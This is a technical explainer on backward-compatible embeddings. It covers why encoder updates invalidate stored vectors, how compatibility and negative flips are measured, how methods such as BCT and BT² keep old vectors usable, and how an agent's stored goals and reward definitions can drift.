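# Backward-compatible embeddings: keeping stored vectors, goals and reward definitions valid when an encoder is updated

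## Why stored embeddings fail when an encoder is updated

Backward-compatible embeddings are vectors from a new version of a machine-learning model that work alongside vectors saved from an older version. Most new models do not produce them, which is a problem for anyone who has saved many old vectors.

### Encoders, embeddings and search

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as an image, a text or a frame from a robot's camera, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list, or vector, is the input's embedding, which is a point in a space with one axis per number. *DuoJEPA* (Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) uses 768 numbers for chest X-rays, medical reports and satellite images. Embeddings are useful because a good encoder places inputs with similar content near each other, even if the individual numbers mean nothing on their own. A program can then judge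 whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

Two measures of closeness between embeddings are common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings is then 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures rank results identically, as OpenAI notes in its guide *Vector embeddings*.

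Stored embeddings are used mainly for search. The operator runs every item in the collection through the encoder once and saves the resulting vectors, which form the gallery. When somebody searches, the encoder turns their photo or question into another vector, the query, and the system returns the gallery items nearest to it. Modern image galleries hold millions and sometimes billions of images, according to *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020).

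When a better encoder becomes available, the operator normally has to run the whole collection through it again to get the benefit, which engineers call backfilling. Shen and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen this in photo software that disables search after an upgrade until it has re-indexed every picture. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as re-encoding everything, building a second index next to the first, checking it, switching the traffic over and retiring the old one. With hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days on specialised chips, and keeping both indexes doubles the storage until the old one is retired. Any team that trained its own models on the old vectors must also retrain them. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a system in which this dependency often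 stretches a migration to months or even quarters.

Backfilling also requires the original image, text or observation behind each vector, so it is impossible if nobody kept that source.

Skipping the backfill may not produce an error. Google's two current Gemini embedding models both output 3,072 numbers by default, so a database will accept vectors from both and compute cosines between them, even though those cosines are meaningless. Google's *Embeddings* documentation calls the two spaces "incompatible" and tells customers to re-embed all their data. Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model* gives the same warning to users of its memory software for AI agents, which stores vectors for messages, facts, preferences and tasks. When the software connects to a database, it checks only how many dimensions the vectors have, so it doesn't detect a switch to a new model with the same number.

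### Why two good encoders disagree

Two encoders that are both good at images generally don't give the same photograph roughly the same vector, because their training doesn't require it.

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. For most encoders the loss depends on relations between embeddings: two pictures of one person should be close, pictures of different people should be far apart. It does not depend on where in the space any of them sit. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, spell out the consequence. Take an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation or reflection of the space, and apply it to every embedding. For any two vectors u and v,

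(Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv,

since QᵀQ is the identity for such a matrix. Every dot product stays the same, so every distance and angle does too, and so does the loss. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one orientation to another, and accidents such as the random starting weights help to settle which one a given run ends up with. Two surveyors could map a town equally well, one with north at the top of the sheet and one with east, and a grid reference from the first map would still land in the wrong street on the second.

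*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to models that embed images and text together, and concludes that two separately trained models are "a priori incomparable" even when they learned from identical data. Gokmen and colleagues qualify this by noting that parts of a network do treat some axes differently from others, so the orientation of an encoder's embedding space may not be entirely arbitrary. But this does not guarantee that two training runs will produce the same orientation.

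A two-dimensional example shows how bad the result can be. Suppose a household robot's old encoder places a picture of the kitchen at (1, 0), and the new encoder is identical except that it rotates every embedding by 90 degrees, so the kitchen moves to (0, 1). The same rotation moves three other scenes. The last column gives the cosine between each scene's old stored vector and a new query made from a picture of the kitchen.

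| Scene | Old embedding | New embedding | Cosine of old vector with new kitchen query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Hallway | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Garden | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Garage | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 |

The cosine between kitchen and hallway is 0.6 in both the old and new encoders, and every other pair also has the same cosine in both. The two encoders are therefore equally good on any test that uses one encoder at a time. But the kitchen's new embedding has a cosine of 0 with its old one, and searching the stored embeddings with the new kitchen embedding returns the garden with a cosine of 1.

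Real systems fail in much the same way. Independently trained image encoders can score close to zero when vectors from one are compared with vectors from another. Maystre and colleagues retrained a film-recommendation model on successive six-month windows of ratings, then used vectors from a later version to search for similar films among vectors from an earlier one. Without correction, the search failed to find them.

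### Three kinds of change

In the kitchen example, the update only changed the coordinates. This is the mildest change an update can make, and it can be fixed by finding the rotation and undoing it. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) distinguishes between features that only appear as different vectors and features that have themselves changed, though it compares successive layers of one network rather than versions of an encoder. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, separately trained encoders differ only by a single rotation, even if one is for images and the other for text. The theorem covers networks that learn by matching the embeddings of two views of the same scene. It assumes that the networks learn from the same pairings of scenes and that the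 best solution is unique up to rotation. Training does not determine which rotation separates the encoders, but it can be found from examples embedded by both. For vectors of k numbers, k suitable examples are enough.

An update can also change how finely the encoder distinguishes things. In *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021) trained an old encoder on 500 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and a new one on all 1,000. The dog breeds were all in the half that the old encoder never saw. Its training didn't require it to separate beagles from foxhounds, so it may place them close together. If the old encoder places them one degree apart and the new one places them thirty degrees apart, no rotation can map the old vectors onto the new ones, because rotations preserve angles. A more flexible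 map that stretches some directions might, provided the one-degree gap reflects a real difference between the dogs and not noise. If someone saved only a single vector meaning "dog", its geometry doesn't determine which of the new breeds it should match. A person has to decide that or go back to the source of the vector.

The problem is worse when an encoder has discarded information that is now needed. Ramanujan and colleagues give the example of an old encoder that only had to separate red objects from blue ones, and so recorded only colour. If the new task also needs shape, no map can convert the old embeddings correctly. A blue circle and a blue square have the same old embedding, and a function gives one output for each input, so it can't give them different new embeddings. Someone must re-encode the source record, unless extra information was saved alongside the old vector, as the paper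 proposes. The new encoder can also discard information that the old one kept. Suppose it has learned to ignore lighting, and the old vector stood for a room with the lamp on. The new encoder has no vector that distinguishes "lamp on" from "lamp off", so re-encoding the original picture would not help, but keeping the old encoder running would.

Most actual updates change more than the coordinates. One upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested replaced MiniLM, a small text encoder, with a better one called bge-base. Recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results, rose from 0.8335 to 0.8805. A method that translates new queries into the old space must therefore reach 94.7% of the new model's recall just to match the old model. The best of five families of learned map reached 64%. The best single rotation reached 46.8%, but would have lost no recall if the upgrade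 had changed only the coordinates.

That pair comes from different developers, and more closely related encoders do better. For the film recommender, where each version was the same model retrained on overlapping data, one fitted rotation made the old and new vectors work together again. But a shared design doesn't guarantee this. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compared small image models that differed only in their random seed, and its results challenge the assumption that angle-preserving transformations mainly account for what such models have in common. The type of model may explain this. Most were variants of the autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstructing half can undo a stretch about as easily as a rotation, so training does little to preserve angles. Gokmen and colleagues also found only a weak rotational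 relation between two encoders when they left out the part of training that linked them, although their encoders handled different kinds of data (X-rays and written reports, for instance), which is a harder case than two versions of one product. Anyone updating an encoder should probably test whether a rotation relates the old and new vectors rather than assume it does.

### What an agent may have stored

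An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Like a search engine, it may save vectors, including a description of the intended outcome. There are three main versions of this.

A goal point is the simplest case. Someone shows a robot a photograph of the finished job, such as a block in its place, and the encoder turns the photograph into a vector. The robot then looks for actions whose predicted result lands near that vector, as in the planner of *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026). According to *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), this recipe "needs nothing beyond a goal image" and has become common. If the system keeps the photograph, it can encode it again after an update. If it kept only the vector, it has the gallery problem for a single vector. The household robot whose saved goal is the kitchen, at (1, 0),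 will drive to the garage after the update, because the new encoder places the garage at (1, 0), and it will measure its remaining distance to the goal as zero.

A concept direction is a vector used to score how strongly something is present. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical example, a detector for harmful requests. It takes the vector x that a language model computes internally for a prompt and outputs w·x + b, where w is the saved direction and b is a constant. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) fits the same formula to the internal vectors of a robot's control model. Such a score can also serve as the reward in training, which makes w part of the definition of what the model should do. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a linear probe on a small language model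 as its main reward. In the toy example, a "kitchen" detector with w = (1, 0) gives the kitchen 1 and the garage 0 under the old encoder, and the reverse under the new one. A detector can also survive an update. Tsatsos found that further training of a language model rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old detector still worked about as well as before. However, the further-trained models started from the old model's weights, so they inherited its coordinates.

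A reward head is a small network that reads an embedding and outputs a reward. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one for a robot arm with tasks such as stacking one bowl on another. Their system predicts the outcome of an action as a vector, and the head scores that vector against the written instruction, so the system doesn't need to decode it into an image for a larger model to judge. During training, the head learned which regions of the embedding space deserve a high score. If the encoder is replaced, different situations may occupy those regions, and the head will still score them as it did the old ones.

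One way to avoid the problem is to keep using the old model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to make fewer false claims, using rewards from probes that read a model's internal vectors. During training, they ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model rather than on the model being trained. This works as long as someone keeps the old model running and its representations are good enough.

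Search engineers have dealt with this problem for years using other methods: training the new encoder to agree with the old one, fixing the coordinates before any update, or learning a map between the two spaces. They judge these methods by whether searches still return good results, and slightly worse results are usually tolerable. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it competently and succeed by its own measure. Methods that keep old vectors usable for search therefore may not keep an agent's stored objective pointing at the same thing.

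## What must be preserved, and how to test it

A search engine's operator wants people to find what they are looking for at least as often after an update as before. Researchers have devised several tests for this, and some can miss more damage than others.

### The strict definition

Shen and colleagues define backward compatibility by comparing distances. Take any two images x and y. Before the update, the system measures the distance d between their old embeddings. After it, the gallery still holds the old vector of y, but x arrives as a new vector. The new encoder is compatible in the strict sense if, for every such pair,

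d(new(x), old(y)) ≤ d(old(x), old(y)) when x and y belong to the same class, and

d(new(x), old(y)) ≥ d(old(x), old(y)) when they belong to different classes.

In face search, a class is one person. The new encoder must place a photograph of Anna at least as close to her stored vectors as the old encoder did, and at least as far from everyone else's. The rotated encoder in the kitchen example fails both conditions, since it moves the kitchen's embedding away from its stored vector and onto the garden's.

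An encoder that meets this definition can't break a search that used to work. Suppose the nearest stored vector to Anna's photograph was another picture of Anna. With the new encoder, that picture is no further away and nobody else's is any closer, so (ties aside) the top result is still a picture of Anna.

Nobody can check this definition, because a gallery of a million images gives a trillion pairs, each of which needs a correct class label, and the definition also covers people who have not yet been added to the gallery. *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result for one training method. The two inequalities hold on average, provided that each class takes up a smaller region of the space after the update, but individual pairs can still violate them.

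### Testing an update on average

For practical use, Shen and colleagues propose a weaker test. Fix a set of queries and a gallery, and let M(a, b) be the search accuracy when encoder a embeds the queries and encoder b embeds the gallery. The update passes if

M(new, old) > M(old, old).

The right-hand side is the old-model baseline, which is the accuracy of the system already running. A copy of the old encoder satisfies the strict definition but fails this test, because it only matches the baseline.

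A second formula, the update gain, measures how much of the possible improvement arrives without backfilling:

gain = [M(new, old) − M(old, old)] / [M(new\*, new\*) − M(old, old)].

Here new\* is the best version of the new encoder that anyone could deploy with a full backfill, including versions trained without regard for compatibility. Suppose the old system scores 0.80, the fully backfilled new one scores 0.85, and new queries on the old gallery score 0.83. The gain is 0.03/0.05, or 60%, and backfilling would add the other 40%. The formula only makes sense for updates that pass the first test, and it becomes unstable when the two encoders are almost equally good, because the denominator is then close to zero.

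An encoder update can pass on one test set and fail on another. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) tested encoders on searches for photographs of landmarks, scored by mean average precision, which is higher when correct images appear nearer the top of the results. One new encoder beat the baseline on Google's landmark collection (11.13 against 9.91) and on Oxford buildings (67.34 against 64.28), but scored lower than the baseline on Paris buildings (79.65 against 83.27).

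The number of test queries and the size of the collection also matter. Zhao and colleagues decided before their experiments to treat recall differences of 0.005 or less as ties. When the new model's recall was higher by at least 0.021, 250 labelled queries were enough to reach the same conclusion as their full set of 3,490. Scores from a collection of one million passages did not carry over reliably to the full 8.8 million, so they recommend measuring on the index that will be used in production.

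A vector stored for years must stay valid through many updates. Biondi and colleagues test this by comparing every later version of the encoder with every earlier one and reporting the share of pairs that pass, which they call Average Compatibility. On one image benchmark, all eight methods they compared passed after a single update. Over a sequence of 31 versions, the best method passed on 49% of the pairs and the other seven on 34% or less.

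### Recall relative to the new model

Papers on learned maps between encoders often report a different number. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) takes queries from the new encoder, translates them into the old space, and divides their recall by that of a fully backfilled new system. The resulting ratio was 95–99%.

It may not be, as the MiniLM upgrade showed. With the scores above, the old system already reaches 94.1% (0.80/0.85) of the new system's recall.

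| New queries on old gallery | Relative recall | Against the old system | Update gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 91.8% | worse | not defined |
| 0.80 | 94.1% | no change | not defined |
| 0.81 | 95.3% | better | 20% |
| 0.83 | 97.6% | better | 60% |
| 0.85 | 100% | better | 100% |

An operator should therefore not make an update with a relative recall of 92%, and an update with 95% delivers a fifth of the benefit. The break-even point is M(old, old)/M(new, new), which rises as the two encoders get closer in quality. It ranged from 91.9% to 99.2% in the 12 upgrades that Zhao and colleagues examined, and for this reason they dispute that published figures for learned maps show a benefit.

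Vejendla's figures are also limited because the experiment counts as correct whichever items the new encoder places nearest to the query. The new system is therefore right by definition, and the old one gets no credit for a good result that the new one misses. The listed baselines include new queries sent to the old index without translation, but not old queries on the old index. The percentages measure how closely the translated search matches the new encoder's results, not whether users would be better off.

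### Negative flips

All these scores are averages over queries, so they can rise while particular searches stop working. Suppose an old system answers 800 of 1,000 queries correctly and its replacement answers 850. The replacement passes the test with the same update gain whether it fixed 50 queries and broke none or fixed 150 and broke 100.

A negative flip is a query that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) studied these flips in image classification and found them even between equally good models. Two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other turns about 5% of all answers from right to wrong without improving overall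 accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to retrieval in 2022. They were interested in updates where the operator deploys the new encoder at once and backfills gradually, so that for a while the gallery mixes old and new vectors. Their negative flip rate is

NFR@k = (queries right before and wrong now) / (queries right before),

where a query is right if a relevant image appears in the top k results. Yan and colleagues divide by all test cases instead, so the 100 broken queries in the example would give 12.5% by the first definition and 10% by the second. Anyone comparing published rates needs to check the denominator.

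The mixed gallery causes flips of its own. If the correct image still has its old vector, with a similarity of 0.6 to the query, and a wrong image already has a new vector with a similarity of 0.7, the wrong image ranks higher, even when the correct one would have come first in an entirely old or entirely new gallery. The usual training for compatibility pulls an image's new embedding towards its own old one and pushes it away from the old embeddings of other classes. Zhang and colleagues also pushed it away from the new embeddings of other classes, so that wrong new vectors would be less likely to outrank correct old ones. This reduced flips but did not eliminate them.

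When the old and new encoders had the same architecture, the usual training still had a much higher flip rate than the modified training. Average precision did not reveal this, because it rose steadily throughout the backfill. The study counted flips only during backfilling and left those that remain afterwards as an open question.

*Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2023) makes the absence of negative flips a condition of a good upgrade, but its formula for this condition requires only that average accuracy never falls as backfilling proceeds. An update could satisfy the formula while breaking a hundred searches that used to work, as long as it fixed a hundred others.

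Negative flips remain common. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, with each of three neural retrievers on three text collections. All three found relevant passages for more queries overall, but each also produced negative flips in every setting. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need several passages to answer, the paper also counted a search as successful only if all the relevant passages were in the top ten. By that measure, the replacements broke 12.3–17.3% of the searches that had worked with BM25.

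### Improvement or fidelity

A search operator doesn't want to preserve the old encoder's mistakes. Yan and colleagues describe the aim as mimicking the old model "only when it is right". Their training method penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's, with extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. On ImageNet this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised overall error by about 0.2 percentage points. Shen and colleagues' compatibility training left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 6.39%.

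The method needs labels that show when the old model was right, but a stored goal may come with no label except the old encoder's output. Suppose the household robot's old encoder places a dark kitchen near the hallway, so the robot never counts a dark kitchen as its goal. The new encoder places dark and bright kitchens close together, so after the update the robot stops in a dark kitchen. The update has fixed a fault if the owner wanted the robot in the kitchen regardless of lighting, but has introduced one if the owner wanted it in a lit room. The owner could say which was intended, but the stored vector doesn't record it.

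"Preserving the objective" can mean keeping the old judgements or staying faithful to what they were meant to measure. Under the first meaning, every changed judgement counts against the update, even if it looks like a correction. A copy of the old encoder therefore gets a perfect score, although it fails the retrieval test. The second meaning requires evidence from outside the encoder, such as human judgements. The first is much easier to measure, since it only requires running both encoders on the same states and comparing the results. It is probably sensible to make this comparison first and then ask people to judge the disagreements. This won't uncover mistakes that the two encoders share, but the update didn't cause those.

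Even the strict definition of compatibility doesn't guarantee that goal checks will give the same results as before, because it allows distances within a class to shrink. Suppose the robot counts the kitchen as reached when its view is within 0.3 of the stored goal, and the view from the kitchen doorway used to be 0.5 away. Both views show the kitchen, so a strictly compatible encoder may put the doorway view 0.25 away. That would be an improvement for a search engine, but it would make the robot stop at the doorway instead of entering the kitchen.

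### Ranking, threshold and direction

What an update must preserve depends on how the agent uses its goal. An agent that picks the best of several predicted outcomes needs the ranking of states by closeness to the goal. An agent that has to decide when to stop needs the threshold at which the goal counts as reached. An agent that improves its plan by small adjustments needs the direction of improvement, meaning which small changes make the score better or worse and which one helps most.

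Suppose the update moves every embedding by one known map, and the operator applies the same map to the stored goal.

| Change | Ranking of states | Old threshold | Direction of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal map | kept | kept | kept |
| Uniform scaling | kept | kept for cosine; distances need a rescaled threshold | kept |
| General linear map | can change | can fail | can change |
| Increasing rescaling of scores | kept | fails unless rescaled too | kept, but step sizes change |

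An orthogonal map is harmless because it preserves all distances and angles. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor and preserves angles (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023), so only distance thresholds need adjusting.

A general linear map can stretch some directions more than others. With the goal at (0, 0), state P at (1, 0) is closer than state R at (0, 2). If the map triples the first coordinate, P moves to (3, 0) and R is now closer. With a distance threshold of 1.5, P also goes from reached to not reached. The map can also change whether a small step reduces the distance to the goal. A step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.8) reduces the distance from 1.41 to 1.36 before the stretch, but increases it from 3.16 to 3.40 afterwards. An agent that adjusted its plan by such steps would reject a change it used to accept.

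This damage is avoidable if the map is invertible and the operator undoes it before measuring distance. For a concept direction w, it is enough to convert w correctly. If the update sends a state's embedding z to Az, the new direction must be (A⁻¹)ᵀw, because

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = w·z.

Every score then stays exactly the same. Moving w to Aw, as if it were an ordinary embedding, generally changes the scores. This difference helps explain a disagreement among researchers who compare neural networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports one argument for ignoring invertible linear maps, which is that a network's next linear layer can undo them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for ignoring only orthogonal maps and uniform scaling. This stricter view is safer for a goal that the agent measures by distance. Under the looser view, test results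 can also be misleading, because with fewer examples than dimensions a linear map can usually match any two sets of vectors exactly. A perfect fit on 500 pairs of 768-number embeddings is therefore no evidence that the encoders agree, and the test has to use pairs that were not used to fit the map.

Rescaled similarity scores are a problem for thresholds even when search works well. *PoTAS* (Byun, Chang and Moon, 2026) compared each query's best-match score before and after two upgrades of image-and-text search. In each upgrade, every new score was higher than every old one, so a cutoff between the two ranges would have rejected every best match under the old system and accepted every one under the new. A single correction fitted on reference data was not a reliable remedy, and when used to merge results from old and new vectors, it did worse than no correction on two of four upgrades. The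 paper also allowed for a score gap that varies from query to query, which would matter to an agent that adds up or compares scores for several goals.

Preserving the ranking of states may also not be enough for an agent that is unsure what its actions will do. Suppose one plan always leads to a state that scores 0.5, and another is equally likely to lead to a state that scores 0 or one that scores 0.9. The first plan has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. Squaring the scores keeps all three states in the same order, but the averages become 0.25 and 0.405, so the agent now prefers the second plan. Only a rescaling that multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant is sure to preserve such choices.

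An operator can test all three properties on a paired sample of states by measuring how often the two encoders order two states the same way, how often they agree on "reached", and how often they agree on whether a small change helps. These measures are also averages over the sample, but a planner searches for the states that score best, so the sample should include states that the updated agent chooses.

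## Training the new encoder to match the old one

The most direct way to keep stored vectors usable is to train the new encoder to produce embeddings that match the old encoder's. Shen and colleagues proposed a method for this, backward-compatible training (BCT), alongside their definition of compatibility. Most later methods either build on BCT or try to fix its drawbacks.

### How backward-compatible training works

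BCT applies to encoders that learn by classifying. During training, a face encoder has an extra layer on top, the classifier, which holds one vector for each person in the training set. The classifier takes the dot product of an image's embedding with each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct person's probability, summed over the training images. Reducing this loss moves each image's embedding towards the correct person's vector and away from the others. The finished search system needs only the encoder, so engineers usually have no further use for the classifier.

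BCT reuses the old classifier. Its vectors stay frozen while the new encoder trains with a new classifier in the usual way. At the same time, the frozen classifier also receives the new encoder's embeddings, and its loss counts towards the total:

total loss = L(new classifier, new encoder; new data) + λ · L(old classifier, new encoder; D)

Here L is the cross-entropy, D is a chosen set of images, and λ is the weight on the second term, which Shen and colleagues call the influence loss.

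The influence loss brings the new embeddings close to the old ones indirectly, since the old embeddings don't appear in the formula. The old training put Anna's old embeddings near her vector in the old classifier, and the influence loss pulls her new embeddings towards the same vector. Because the old classifier is frozen, it can't rotate along with the embeddings, so it also fixes the orientation of the space, which ordinary training leaves open.

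The simplest choice for D is the old training set, because the old classifier has a vector for everyone in it. The new data usually contains other people too, and there are two ways to include them. One is to run the old encoder on a new person's photographs and use the average embedding as that person's classifier vector. The other is distillation, which leaves the old classifier unchanged. For a new face, the old encoder and classifier might give a probability of 40% for Anna and 30% for Maria, and the new encoder learns to produce an embedding for which the old classifier gives the same probabilities.

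Backward-compatible training (BCT) mainly keeps each class in the same part of the embedding space. It does little to preserve differences between images of the same class, such as whether a kitchen's lamp is on or off.

### The face-recognition experiment

Shen and colleagues trained their encoders on IMDB-Face, a collection of 1.7 million photographs of 59,000 celebrities. They trained the old encoder on photographs of half of these people and the new one on photographs of all of them. They tested on IJB-C, a separate benchmark with 3,531 people. Its search score is the percentage of queries for which the system finds the right person when the threshold is set so that 1% of searches for people outside the gallery produce a false match.

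| Query encoder | Gallery encoder | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.34 |
| New, trained independently | Old | 0.0 |
| New, squared-distance penalty | Old | 0.50 |
| New, BCT on old training images | Old | 67.23 |
| New, BCT with distillation | Old | 69.02 |
| New, BCT with class averages | Old | 70.70 |
| New, BCT with class averages | Same as query | 74.40 |
| New, trained independently | Same as query | 76.88 |

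All three forms of BCT beat the old-model baseline. The best one had an update gain of 65%, meaning it delivered 65% of the improvement available from a full backfill. Its update gain was lower, at 30%, on verification, the task of deciding whether two sets of photographs show the same person.

The squared-distance penalty is probably what most people would try first. It adds the sum of the squared distances between each image's new and old embeddings to the loss. A new encoder that matched the old one exactly would have scored 59.34, so the penalty can't have brought the two sets of embeddings close together for the people in the test. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty is too local and restrictive because it ties each image to a single point. That may not be the whole explanation, since some later methods match individual vectors successfully. The balance between the penalty and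 the main loss in this experiment could also have contributed to the failure.

With the gallery fully backfilled with its own embeddings, the best BCT encoder scored 74.40, about 2.5 points below the independently trained one. An operator who uses BCT to avoid downtime and then backfills anyway therefore ends up with a slightly worse system than one who ignored compatibility from the start.

BCT also helps little when the new model is only slightly better. In another run, the old encoder was trained on 90% of the data. New queries against its gallery scored 74.57, compared with 74.52 for the old system, and the verification score fell from 86.58 to 86.27.

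### Chained updates and failures

When an encoder is updated repeatedly, each new version may be trained to match only its immediate predecessor. Shen and colleagues tested a chain of three versions, trained on 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. On the gallery embedded by the first version, the first version scored 22.57, the second 39.00 and the third 36.10.

The third version therefore passed the test even though its training never involved the first. But it did worse on that gallery than the second version, despite having twice as much training data, so some compatibility was lost. The first version was also easy to beat. These three versions provide little evidence about longer chains, where compatibility was much harder to keep in Biondi and colleagues' test.

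BCT failed outright in two cases. In the first, the new encoder ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It scored 17.73 on the old gallery, far below the baseline of 59.34, probably because the old embeddings contain negative numbers and the new encoder couldn't produce vectors in much of the old space.

In the second case, the old encoder was trained with a plain softmax classifier and the new one with a cosine-margin loss. New queries scored 45.46, against 54.16 for the old system. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the drastic change of loss. A plain softmax classifier can use an embedding's length as well as its direction, whereas a cosine-margin loss depends only on angles. When the old encoder used a normalised softmax, which also ignores length, BCT worked again (71.16 against 64.32). So a team that wants compatible updates should avoid changing how its encoder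 uses length.

### Why matching the old space holds the new model back

An encoder trained with BCT has to align with the old embedding space and also learn from new data, and these demands can conflict. *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2024) explains that alignment stops the new model from arranging the space to suit what it has learned from the new data.

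In the beagle and foxhound example, suppose the old encoder uses two numbers and places every hound at (1, 0) and every cat at (0, 1). The average old embedding is the same for both breeds, so the influence loss pulls both towards (1, 0), while training the new classifier pushes them apart. The new encoder could place beagles at (0.8, 0.6) and foxhounds at (0.8, −0.6), which gives the two breeds a cosine of 0.28. But beagles would then have a cosine of 0.6 with the stored cats, up from 0, so searches for beagles would be much more likely to return cats.

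Adding a third number to the new vectors removes the conflict. The new encoder can place beagles at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and foxhounds at (0.8, 0, −0.6), again with a cosine of 0.28. To search the old gallery, the system drops the third number from the query and rescales the rest to length 1. Both breeds then become (1, 0), the same vector the old encoder gave them. Searches of the old gallery still can't separate beagles from foxhounds, just as they couldn't with the old encoder, but searches of newly embedded images can.

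Some researchers have kept the size of the embedding and changed the compatibility loss instead. Ricci and colleagues describe one variant that uses a graph connecting all the old class centres to refine how each relates to its neighbours. *RELAY* (Wang, Qin and Zhang, 2026) summarises an adversarial variant called AdvBCT, which trains the new embeddings to resemble the old ones in overall distribution and keeps each within a flexible boundary around its old class centre. *BT²* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that more sophisticated losses have had limited success, and proves that in some cases compatibility must hold the new model back significantly. Its method and that of Ricci and colleagues both add dimensions to the embedding.

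### Giving new information its own dimensions

Making the vectors longer is not enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues added 32 dimensions to the vectors in ordinary BCT and found no clear advantage, since nothing in the training directs the incompatible information into the extra dimensions.

BT² uses learned rotations. Each is a matrix Q = e^A, where Aᵀ = −A. Then QᵀQ = e^(−A)e^A = I, so Q remains a rotation and loses no information however training adjusts A.

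With old and new embeddings of 128 numbers each, BT² works as follows:

1. The engineers first train a new model without regard for compatibility, to serve as a reference.
2. The final encoder learns to produce 128 numbers that match the reference model's embedding.
3. A learned rotation rearranges these numbers, and the method splits the result into a block of 96 and a block of 32.
4. The block of 96 joins 32 further numbers, which can carry information that only the old encoder used. A second rotation mixes them, and training makes the resulting 128 numbers match the old encoder's embedding.
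5. The final embedding consists of these 128 numbers followed by the leftover block of 32, or 160 in all.

Training matches only the first 128 numbers to the old encoder, so leaving incompatible information in the last 32 makes the match easier. Both rotations are reversible, so the 160 numbers still contain everything from step 2.

Ricci and colleagues use a simpler design that needs no reference model. They also lengthen the embedding by 32 numbers, but apply the compatibility losses only to the original 128. All 160 numbers then pass through a learned rotation, called the orthogonal transformation layer, and into the new classifier. After training, they discard the layer and the classifier.

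Both papers tested an update from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their old models used the same type of network and 128-dimensional embeddings. The scores are the percentage of queries whose nearest gallery image belongs to the same class.

| Method | Zhou and colleagues: old gallery | Zhou and colleagues: own gallery | Ricci and colleagues: old gallery | Ricci and colleagues: own gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
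| Old model | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| New, independent | 0.1 | 67.9 | 0.1 | 69.1 |
| BCT | 41.3 | 63.7 | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| BT² | 47.8 | 66.5 | 50.2 | 67.8 |
| Orthogonal layer | – | – | 50.7 | 69.7 |

Extra dimensions help in both papers, but the results for BCT differ by 7 points, with BCT failing to match the old model in one paper and comfortably beating it in the other. BT² and the orthogonal layer differ by only half a point on the old gallery, so implementation and tuning may matter more than the choice between these two methods.

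It is also unclear how much the rotation contributes to the second design. A linear classifier can compute the same functions with or without a rotation before it, so the layer doesn't rule out any solution, though it may change which one training finds. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image collection, removing the orthogonality lowered the score on the old gallery from 41.37 to 40.11. The method slightly outscored the independent model on its own gallery, but it used 160 numbers per embedding instead of 128.

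The number of extra dimensions can matter a lot. When Ricci and colleagues gave BT² 128 extra dimensions on CIFAR-100, its score on the old gallery fell to 8.98, well below the old model's 31.32, while the orthogonal layer scored 40.65. Zhou and colleagues saw no similar drop when they did the same on ImageNet with a different new architecture.

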